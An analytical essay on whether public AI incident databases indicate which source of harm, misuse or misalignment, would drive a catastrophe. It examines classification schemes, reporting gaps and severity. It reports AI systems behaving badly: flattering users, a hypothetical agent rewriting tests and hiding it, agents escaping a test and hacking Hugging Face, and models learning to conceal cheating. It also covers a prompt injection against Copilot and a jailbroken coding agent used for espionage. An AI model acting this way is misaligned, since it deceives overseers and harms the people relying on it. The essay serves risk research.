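# Whether the record of AI harms to date indicates which source will cause catastrophe

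## The question and the inference behind it

AI systems already cause harm, and several organisations record the cases in public databases. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system contributed to actual harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Most recorded incidents involve people misusing a system or a system failing at its job. Until 2026, few clearly came from a system pursuing aims its developer did not intend. This began to change that year with incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

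People who work on AI risk disagree about whether this pattern indicates what would cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control, far beyond any harm recorded so far. The answer matters because misuse and the system itself call for different defences. A developer worried about misuse tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, while one worried about the system has to watch it as a security team watches an insider it does not trust.

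Developers of most technologies can release a product in stages, see what goes wrong and fix it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, calls this "observe and mitigate" and rejects it for harms that would damage humanity as a whole, because even one such harm would be too many. It gives the example of scientists on the Manhattan Project, who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theory. Waiting for the record of AI harms to show which source will cause catastrophe is therefore a bad plan, though the record so far might still be a clue.

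### Four sources of harm

Shah and colleagues divide AI harms by source: a hostile user, a hostile system, the complexity of the world, or bad incentives among many parties.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, a fraudster might use a system to imitate the voice of a victim's relative on the phone. Shah and colleagues also require that the harm go against the developer's wishes. Without that condition, misuse also includes cases where a developer or government builds a system in order to hurt people, which a discussion of catastrophe should include.

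Malfunction, which Shah and colleagues call "mistakes", is harm from a system that errs or fails without knowing that its action is harmful or unwanted. Their everyday example is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark as serious advice and suggested adding glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

An AI system is misaligned when it knowingly acts in ways its developer did not intend. Flattery is an everyday example. An assistant may praise an argument if the user says she likes it and criticize the same argument if she says she dislikes it. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, the assistant's verdict matched the user's stated view 80% of the time. Developers do not want this, but human raters tend to reward agreement during training.

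Structural risk is harm that arises from the interactions and incentives of many actors, with no single actor at fault. For example, if every website fills up with cheap machine-written text, readers may no longer know what to trust, even though no publisher meant to confuse them.

The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues interpret broadly. On their account, a system knows the reason for its output if that reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it, even if it could never put the reason into words. A lending model that marks down applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned, because the bias is in the model. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral counts as a mistake, because nobody had told the system where the user was.

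Many people would classify the lending model as a malfunction, and the choice affects any count of harms by source. Under the broad sense of "knowingly", misalignment has been in the record for as long as biased models have. Under a narrow sense, in which the system represents what its developer wants and acts against it anyway, clear cases were scarce before 2026. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact in the same files and still disagree about whether misalignment was common or nearly absent in a year such as 2024.

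### Events with more than one cause

Older writing on AI risk often used only two categories, accident and misuse. The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that neither fits the danger he expects ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). "Accident", he argued, makes a harm sound unforeseeable when the people involved should have known better and some of them did. "Misuse" suggests someone who wants to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. Krueger expects the danger to come from ordinary selfishness, with people accepting some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, in a market that rewards haste. He thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change.

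In a comment on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah, first author of the later DeepMind plan, pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes while calling them accidents. He added that "structural" may let everyone off more lightly, since it suggests that no particular person was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some way of distinguishing catastrophes that a system's operators wanted from those they did not, because newcomers tend to assume that everyone is talking about the first kind. But he agreed that the categories of accident and misuse leave gaps. If two countries each use an advanced AI to win a war and humanity dies in the crossfire, the systems did roughly what their operators asked, yet calling either side's conduct misuse also seems wrong.

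Krueger criticised the division of AI harms into two categories, accident and misuse. DeepMind uses four, including one for structural risk, but this only partly answers him, because he argues that bad incentives contribute to the other kinds of harm as well. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer he recommends, similarly argues that the split between accident and misuse misses a technology's indirect effects. Shah and colleagues accept that DeepMind's categories overlap and do not cover everything. They grouped harms by which defences would help, and for that purpose an event can belong to two groups at once, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself.

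Overlap between sources makes it hard to say which one will cause a catastrophe. A source's risk share is the fraction of the total probability of catastrophe that is due to it. Suppose a catastrophe would require both a misaligned system and a commercial race that led its developer to skip a test. Removing either would prevent the catastrophe, so each accounts for 100% of the risk, and the shares add up to 200%. To make them add up to 100%, someone has to choose a tie-breaking rule. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger suggested that if a would-be dictator builds an AI he cannot control, the result should count as an accident, because what he wanted no longer makes any difference. That rule is sensible, though a prosecutor would probably choose a different one.

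### Three questions that sound like one

"What is the main danger from AI?" can mean at least three things: which source causes the most incidents, which has caused the most harm so far, or which is most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The source with the most incidents may not be the one that has done the most harm. Suppose malfunctions have caused 900 incidents with one unit of harm each, and misuse has caused 10 incidents with 200 units each. Misuse has then caused more harm, 2,000 units to 900, despite far fewer incidents. Neither the number of incidents nor the total harm shows which source is most likely to kill a great many people, and it could be one that has caused no incidents at all.

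Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect such gaps. They judge that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, however often mistakes happen. They reason that defences built to stop an intelligent adversary will usually stop mistakes too, and that ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human error very rare. They allow two exceptions: an AI system that invents a dangerous technology without realising it, and military uses, where competition may push armed forces to deploy a system despite the stakes.

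### The inference in five steps

Getting from a list of incidents to a claim about catastrophe requires roughly the following reasoning, where X is whichever source leads the list.

1. Most recorded harms have source X.
2. The record is a fair sample of how AI causes harm.
3. The causes of small harms are also the causes of very large ones.
4. Future systems will resemble present ones in the relevant ways.
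5. So X will probably cause a catastrophe, if one comes.

The conclusion concerns who or what would be responsible if a catastrophe occurred, and it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and good evidence for one does not support the next.

Incident databases, and the rules their editors use to assign causes, are relevant to step 1, the claim that X leads the list. The lending model example shows how much can depend on those rules.

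Whether the record is a fair sample depends on who notices a harm, who reports it, and how much people use each kind of system. Dividing the number of incidents by this usage, called exposure, gives a rate. Someone who loses money to a fake phone call usually finds out, but someone with a bad business plan may never learn that an assistant's praise for it was flattery.

Whether small harms predict large ones is a question for statistics and the history of other hazards. In some fields they predict them well. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can model how frequency falls as energy rises, and can extend the curve to impacts larger than any observed. This works because the same physical process produces small and large impacts. Narayanan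 and Kapoor argue that the unknowns with AI concern technological progress and governance, and that nobody has a comparable curve.

Past harms look like weak evidence about catastrophe even within a single source, such as misuse. According to Shah and colleagues, most publicly known misuse as of April 2025 involved manipulating information, typically through deepfakes of politicians or impersonation on scam calls. The severe misuse they fear includes attacks with engineered pathogens and large-scale cyberattacks. The frequency of deepfakes is poor evidence about the risk of a pathogen attack.

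Researchers can partly test the resemblance between present and future systems by measuring what systems can do and their propensities, meaning how readily they behave in a given way when they are able to. The worry is a capability threshold, a level of ability below which a given kind of harm cannot occur. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities will not leap far ahead in one step as long as developers' inputs grow gradually. This supports a resemblance between one generation of systems and the next, but much less over many generations, and they also think that AI may speed up AI research so much that many generations arrive in a short time. They do not let the record set their priorities either. They are most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal it knows its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. One ingredient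 is a system that learns the wrong goal from its training, and they wrote in 2025 that they had not yet observed this producing long-term goals.

Someone could doubt all four premises and still think the pattern is some evidence. Its strength depends on how probable the record would be if misuse has the larger share of the risk, compared with if misalignment does. To use made-up figures, a record like the one up to 2025, with few clear cases of misalignment in the narrow sense, might have had a 95% chance of arising if misuse has the larger share. If misalignment has the larger share but its harms need abilities that systems did not yet have, the same record might still have had an 80% chance. The ratio is 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.19, so a person who began at even odds should move to about 54% for misuse. If dangerous misalignment would have caused visible trouble early, the 80% might instead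 be 20%, and the same person should move to about 83%. Most of the disagreement is about how probable the record would be if misalignment has the larger share.

### The inference in public argument

The argument usually circulates in a shortened form, as a ranking of worries. A well-known example is Narayanan and Kapoor's *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence* (WIRED, 2024). The headline is more fairly read as advice about the near term than as a verdict on what would cause a catastrophe. If misuse has been the main trouble so far, it will probably be the main trouble next year. That forecast depends only on a decent record and on systems changing little in twelve months, so it does not require step 3. Still, a reader could easily take the headline as a verdict on catastrophe, because superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is the usual culprit in stories about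 one.

Narayanan and Kapoor could not easily defend the stronger claim, given what they have written about probabilities. Estimates from past observation need a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one in question, and they hold that human extinction by AI has none. They wrote this against forecasters who publish alarming odds, but it applies equally to anyone who uses past incidents to show that misuse is the likelier cause of extinction. Others do try to find reference classes, and their results vary widely. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, derived starting probabilities for extinction caused by advanced AI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the comparisons.

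Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt superintelligence for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. These arguments are about concepts and how technologies spread, so they could be right or wrong whatever the incident databases contain.

Similar rankings have appeared since the agent incidents. In September 2026, after a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off new warnings about extinction, the columnist Carl Franzen (2026) wrote in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that he worried less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

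By then others were drawing the opposite conclusion from the newest incidents in the record. OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, called the episode a "warning shot" for the world. The Indian Express, in *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* (2026), noted that people who had first discussed such behaviour as agents getting round safeguards were now citing it as evidence that more capable systems may become hard to control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

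The argument from the agent incidents has the same five steps, with misalignment as X. A reader who doubts that scam calls are evidence that misuse will cause a catastrophe has to ask whether a break-in by agents trying to find out how a test was graded is evidence that misalignment will. Both inferences depend on whether small harms and very large ones have the same causes.

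## What the public incident databases show

Most published counts of AI harms are based on the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains it. Anyone can submit a news story about AI going wrong, and editors review the submissions and merge stories about the same event into a single entry. By March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

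The database counts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system as an incident. It keeps a separate list of "issues" for harms that are only anticipated. It includes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT, as an incident because of the reported link between his death and the chatbot. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT encouraged him.

Each entry represents one event, whatever its size. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database might count all of those images as one entry, the same as a single fake phone call.

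Other collections define an incident differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that gathers cases automatically and uses a broader definition. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded it for both reasons. A third collection, AIAAIC, requires a sudden event that becomes public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions include potential harm that never occurred and others exclude it. Totals from different collections are therefore not comparable.

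The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. It does not collect incidents itself. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the current total at 1,600 incidents. The tracker is useful because the database hosts several classification schemes but, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, its editors have not applied any of them to every entry.

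### How a news story becomes a category

The tracker uses a scheme that researchers first devised for sorting descriptions of AI risks, and only later turned on events that had happened. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page sets out the definitions. Each incident gets four labels:

- Entity is the main cause of the harm as the source presents it: an AI system, a human, or something else.
- Intent is whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.
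- Timing is whether it happened before or after the product reached end users.
- Domain is one of seven kinds of risk, such as misinformation or malicious use, with about two dozen subdomains between them.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) described how the tool he built assigned these labels as of April 2025. For each incident, it sent two requests to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In response to the first, the model summarised the news reports, identified the harms and chose the labels. In response to the second, it rated the severity of each harm on separate scales for physical harm, financial loss and eight other categories. For this rating it saw only a structured list of harms, because commentary in the original stories had led to misjudgements. The model also wrote a short justification for each decision so that people could trace mistakes.

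Spot checks suggested that about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from what a human would give. For the current version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative claims that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article supporting this claim has not yet appeared, and the team says elsewhere on its website that it has not finished a systematic validation study. The claim would also be less reassuring if experts often disagreed with each other, which seems possible because the scheme is so open to interpretation.

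Other projects handle the same problem differently. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time. *RiskNet* (2026), a separate dataset of news stories, uses the same labels for entity, intent and timing but drops the "other" option, so every story must be attributed to either a human or an AI system.

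The scheme works well for a fraud case in which a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after hearing a fake version of her daughter's voice. The cause is a human, the harm was intentional, the product was already in use, and the domain is malicious use, with the subdomain "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Even here, the cause could instead be classified as an AI system, because the definitions list "generating harmful content" as an example of harm that an AI system causes.

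Chatbot failures are harder to classify. Li and colleagues studied several incidents in which people presented false information from a chatbot in court, and attributed them both to the system making something up and to the user not checking it. The tracker's scheme allows only one entity per incident, and the natural choice is an AI system, acting unintentionally, after deployment. The domain could be misinformation, because the output was false, system failure, because the model was unreliable, or human-computer interaction, because the user relied on it too much. Each domain is defensible, but the incident adds to the count of system failures only if it is classified as one.

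Suppose a manager tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent cannot fix the program, so it rewrites the tests and hides the change, and the company's product breaks a week later. Under the scheme, this is an intentional act by an AI system, in the subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But the model that labels incidents can classify it this way only if the news story describes what the agent did and reports that it hid the change. If the journalist knew only that an AI tool had broken the company's software, the model would probably label the harm unintentional and file it under "lack of capability or robustness". Both subdomains belong to the domain of system safety, failures and limitations, so a chart of the seven domains would not distinguish a misaligned act from a simple bug.

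Coders could classify the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which became public in July 2026, in two ways. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises an assessment of the attack by an expert panel that the General Assembly set up. The panel's "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which could put the event under security vulnerabilities, in the domain of privacy and security. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions, which would put the event under AI pursuing its own goals. Because the agents were under evaluation at the time, the event would also count as pre-deployment, as very few incidents do.

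### Shares and trends

Exact counts are available for an earlier set of 988 incidents. That set probably predates the agent incidents of 2026, since the database had passed 1,300 entries by March of that year.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
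| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% |

Misuse led system failure by only 22 incidents. If the model had filed 23 of the misinformation cases under system failure, a choice like the one in the court cases, system failure would have led. Most harms from structural causes, such as competition between developers, would fall in the last row, which is small partly because the database records single events.

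The labels for cause are more puzzling. Of the 988 incidents, 416 were labelled intentional, but only 281 were labelled as caused mainly by a human, and another 8 by neither a human nor an AI system. At least 127 incidents must therefore be labelled both intentional and caused by AI. These cannot all be AI systems pursuing their own aims, because the domain that covers such behaviour contains almost nothing but ordinary unreliability. More likely, in many of these cases a person intended the harm and the model labelled the AI system as the cause. Filtering for intentional harm by AI systems would mostly return incidents that do not involve misalignment.

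About half of the incidents in the tracker's larger set of 1,600 are intentional, up from 42% in the earlier set. Malicious actors are still the largest domain, followed by system failures. Only 2% of incidents happened before deployment, the same share as in the earlier set.

Misuse accounts for a growing share of recorded incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents with an intentional cause rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the model attributed to humans. The share from fraud and manipulation also rose, while the share from lack of capability fell. Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of all incidents had also grown, partly because journalists were paying more attention to AI.

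These trends followed a change in technology. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most cited systems in the reports. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Somebody reading the record in 2021 might well have concluded that the main danger from AI was unreliable or biased software, and would not have foreseen the wave of fraud that began once convincing fakes became cheap to make. This weakens any forecast from the present record that assumes future systems will resemble present ones. AI agents, another new kind of system, could again change which systems are cited most.

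Direct counts from the database also show that most incidents logged in 2025 involved deepfakes. TechRound reported that the publication Cybernews examined all 346 incidents from that year and found that 179 involved fake audio, video or images and 132 were frauds. Because 107 of the frauds used deepfakes, 204 incidents, or 59% of the total, involved deepfakes, fraud or both. One victim, a widow in Britain, lost £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa.

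Li and colleagues did the most careful coding by hand. They collected every incident involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, 499 cases in total. Two of them agreed on the categories using a random tenth of the data, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. A case could have several causes. Malicious use was the most common individual cause, contributing to 198 cases, about 40%. At least one cause related to how people used the systems, such as careless or undisclosed use, appeared in 301 cases, about 60%. Made-up information appeared in 56 cases.

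This method has its own problems. When a report did not establish whether anyone was harmed, the researchers imagined the worst case and coded that. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the advice was wrong. They also found 14 kinds of cause, none of which is a system pursuing its own aim, so they would have coded a misaligned act as something like a failure of safety guardrails.

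An earlier study, by Velázquez and colleagues, used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most of the harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. In their data, the result also depends on the type of output. Malicious use was the most common cause for systems that make images, audio or video, while made-up information was prevalent for systems that write text. So it was fair to say that misuse caused most of the harm from image and voice generators in 2025, but this was not true of AI in general a few years earlier.

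### Common misuse and catastrophic misuse

These counts include very few cases of the kinds of misuse that people fear could cause catastrophe. Of the 283 misuse incidents in the earlier set, 193 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and 84 were disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns. At most 6 were in the subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and some of those may be minor, since it includes any use of AI to write malware.

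The same subtraction for system failures gives a similar result. Of the 261 incidents in that domain, 253 were due to lack of capability or robustness, which leaves at most 8 for everything else, including AI systems pursuing their own goals. Misuse therefore led misalignment by a wide margin overall, but the subdomains closest to catastrophe held at most 6 misuse incidents and at most 8 misalignment incidents, too few to rank the two sources. Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of misalignment, many of the 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation in the same set would also count.

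Recorded misuse differs from catastrophic misuse in motive as well as means. A fraudster wants money and gains nothing from killing anyone. Someone planning a pandemic needs laboratory skills and materials, and must also want to kill on a vast scale, which very few people do.

The gap is narrowest for cyberattacks, and the most serious case on record is one that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September. Attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into carrying out break-ins. The agent automated 80–90% of the work, from scouting targets to gathering data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology and financial companies, chemical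 manufacturers and government agencies. They breached a small number of them, as Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Most of the evidence about this case comes from Anthropic, which had the records of what its agent did and also had an interest in how the case looked. If its account is right, the case matters because the same skills would help in an attack on a power grid or a water system. But the attackers were spying, and a state that wants to read a chemical company's files does not necessarily want to blow up its plant. The case is better evidence about what AI systems can help people do than about whether anyone will use them for mass harm. The record has no comparable case for biological weapons.

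### Severe incidents

A better test of the inference would look only at the worst incidents and ask whether the same source leads. The tracker makes this possible in principle. Its website has ready-made charts for the causes of "severe or catastrophic" incidents and for the intent behind those with severe physical harm, but the findings that accompany them give no shares for either group. ("Catastrophic" here is a grade for harms that have already happened, none of them close to mass death.)

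Errors in the severity ratings would also make such shares unreliable. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe, and that the model wrongly rates 2% of the others as severe. The list of severe incidents would then hold about 20 genuine cases and about 20 mistakes, and the mistakes could determine which cause ranks first. This is a realistic worry, because spot checks found around a fifth of ratings off by a point or two.

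The closest the tracker comes to measuring severity is to sort incidents by the categories of the EU's AI Act. Of the incidents, 5% would fall in the "unacceptable" class and 26% in the "high risk" class. These classes grade the type of use, and a high-risk system can do very little damage in a particular incident.

Cybernews came closer to ranking incidents by severity. It treated violent or unsafe content as the gravest category for 2025, with 37 of the 346 incidents, or about 11%. The category includes Adam Raine's death and cases in which chatbots gave dangerous advice about self-harm. It also includes tests rather than actual harms, such as one in which an IT professional got a chatbot named Nomi to produce instructions for murder. Deepfakes were the largest category overall, but not clearly the largest among the worst outcomes. The 37 cases are too few and too mixed to support a firm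 conclusion, but they suggest that the ranking of categories can change with severity.

### Observed and anticipated risks

Expert assessments draw on more than the databases. The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists and other experts, separates harms that have already happened from those that may come. The panel published it in July 2026, ahead of a fuller report in 2027.

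The harms the panel treats as observed include sexual deepfakes, criminals using AI in cyberattacks, and severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal, linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. The panel also reports growing evidence of AI agents violating instructions. Looking ahead, it worries that AI may let novices misuse biotechnology and other dangerous tools, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

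Misuse and misalignment each appear on both sides of this division. Observed misuse includes deepfakes and cyberattacks, and anticipated misuse includes attacks with biological agents. Shah and colleagues classify flattery as misalignment, and the panel links it to documented deaths, so misalignment is also among the observed harms. In the tracker, the same deaths could fall under toxic content or overreliance, where someone counting misalignment would not look for them.

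The panel reports studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological or chemical weapons. The databases contain no such attacks, but the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions on the subject and describes the extent of the risk as poorly understood.

The panel does not say which source is likelier to cause a catastrophe. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said in the UN (2026) press release for the report that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, for what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until acting may be too late. Since Bengio is the first-named author of one report and co-chair of the panel behind the other,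 their agreement on this point does not come from two independent groups.

In September 2026 the panel added the brief on the Hugging Face attack. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control based on the attack, nor does it treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Neither the July report nor the September brief covers military uses of AI, because the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters.

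## What the counts leave out

Each source's share of the incidents in a database reflects its share of AI harms overall only if harms from different sources are about equally likely to be recorded. This is doubtful, and most of the known gaps suggest that the databases underrepresent misaligned acts relative to frauds.

### Three factors in one number

For any kind of harm, the number of recorded incidents is the product of three factors:

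recorded incidents = harms per use × exposure × share of harms that someone notices and reports

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, it causes harm once in every 10,000 uses, and 5% of the harms reach a database. The database then gains 5 entries. If it gains 10 the next year, the system may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used it twice as often, or journalists may have covered twice as many of its failures. To calculate any one of these factors from the count, a researcher needs outside data on the other two.

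In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the factors for one harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, an apparent sixfold rise.

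Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also reported how often its models responded badly in such cases. Using these figures and estimates of the number of users, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of bad responses therefore rose by about two thirds, while the share of these conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%.

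These estimates are rough because they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The totals may also be too high, since OpenAI measured bad responses on conversations it considered challenging. The researchers' simulation gave only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. Still, such errors cannot explain the gap between a dozen entries and millions of conversations. Most of the gap probably exists because few of these conversations ended in a death or injury that a newspaper would report.

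### Self-driving cars in California

Estimates like these are hard to check because nobody knows the true numbers. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Every company that tests them on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these reports to test how well a press-based database reflects the real pattern of harm.

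They took their approach from disease surveillance. Health agencies often have to act on late and incomplete case counts, so they ask which phase an outbreak is in rather than how many people are ill. Abraham and colleagues proposed six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has observed a case, which may only mean that nobody has detected one.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use.
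3. Rapid expansion: cases grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate stays high.
5. Endemic and mitigated: cases continue, but controls have reduced their rate and severity.
6. Rare and mitigated: cases are few and mild, and controls work.

The AI Incident Database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 reports. The mean delay between an event and its report was 170 days. A curve fitted to the delays implies a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports probably accounts for much of the mean. In any given month, the database would still be missing some events from the past half year.

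The press-based series matched the state's record poorly. From January 2019 the database gained at most 4 of these incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month from each series, the phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

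The mileage figures also changed the apparent trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, but the number per million miles fell. The fall was small enough to be due to chance.

The test was probably a little unfair to the database. The press-based series seems to have included supervised Tesla cars and some incidents outside California. Collision reports also count a scraped bumper the same as a death, while journalists have little reason to write about the bumper. When the researchers set the Tesla cases aside and read the California stories one by one, they could tell that the company Cruise arrived in 2022 and withdrew in October 2023, the period of greatest risk in the state's data. Already knowing the industry's history helped them. Even so, the database seems more useful as a collection of cases to read than as a measure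 of how often harm occurs.

### Deepfakes, where nobody counts the uses

The second case study by Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. No law requires people to report how many deepfakes they make, so the researchers had no reliable record to compare with press coverage. They used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a stand-in for exposure, and Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

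The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series rose about a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for the next 43 months. This suggests that a raw count can show a change late as well as misstate its size. The date held up when the researchers varied their assumptions, but the analysis depends on GitHub popularity, which measures interest in the tools rather than the number of forgeries. They acknowledge that their phases describe reporting relative to tool availability, not the rate of harm.

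Labelling the latest period also required judgement. Under the six-phase rules it was "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had lastingly reduced deepfake harm. Mengesha and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, considered deepfake scams separately and concluded that the data did not support any classification. The two teams therefore disagree on whether anyone can tell if deepfakes are becoming more harmful per use.

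### Why detection differs by source

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and disclose it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of harms passed each filter, only 12% would pass all six. Small differences between sources at each filter can therefore produce a large difference in the share of their harms that gets counted.

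Fraud passes these filters fairly easily. Victims eventually notice the missing money and have a reason to complain, and a cloned voice is plainly a use of AI. Fraud also makes a good news story, and since 2021 the median delay for deepfake reports has been one day. A fraud can be recorded even if the fraudster is never caught. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that 9.4% of 962 incidents had no known developer or deployer, and that 80% of these involved deepfakes. Some victims keep quiet out of embarrassment, so the record of fraud is also incomplete.

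A chatbot's user sees its mistakes but may not recognise them. Most mistakes are too trivial for a newspaper to report, and slow harms often involve no single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces anything that could be reported.

A misaligned act is harder to recognise, partly because it can look just like a bug. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases usually lack logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning. Their example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed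 to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Under the narrow definition of misalignment, the first could be a malfunction and the second a misaligned act.

Even with full access, investigators cannot always determine the cause. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only hypothesise about which training changes were responsible. An agent may also hide what it is doing. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning openly about cheating on their tasks, and found that this could teach them to hide the cheating.

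People who see a misaligned act may have no reason to publicise it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathers apparent cases from posts on X, notes that developers inside companies may be unable to share transcripts and that less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. Many such acts happen before a product's release, in a laboratory where only the developer is watching. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share what they find, and outsiders learned of some of the agent incidents of 2026 only when a company disclosed them. The tracker's 2% share for incidents before deployment is therefore a poor guide to how often systems misbehave in laboratories.

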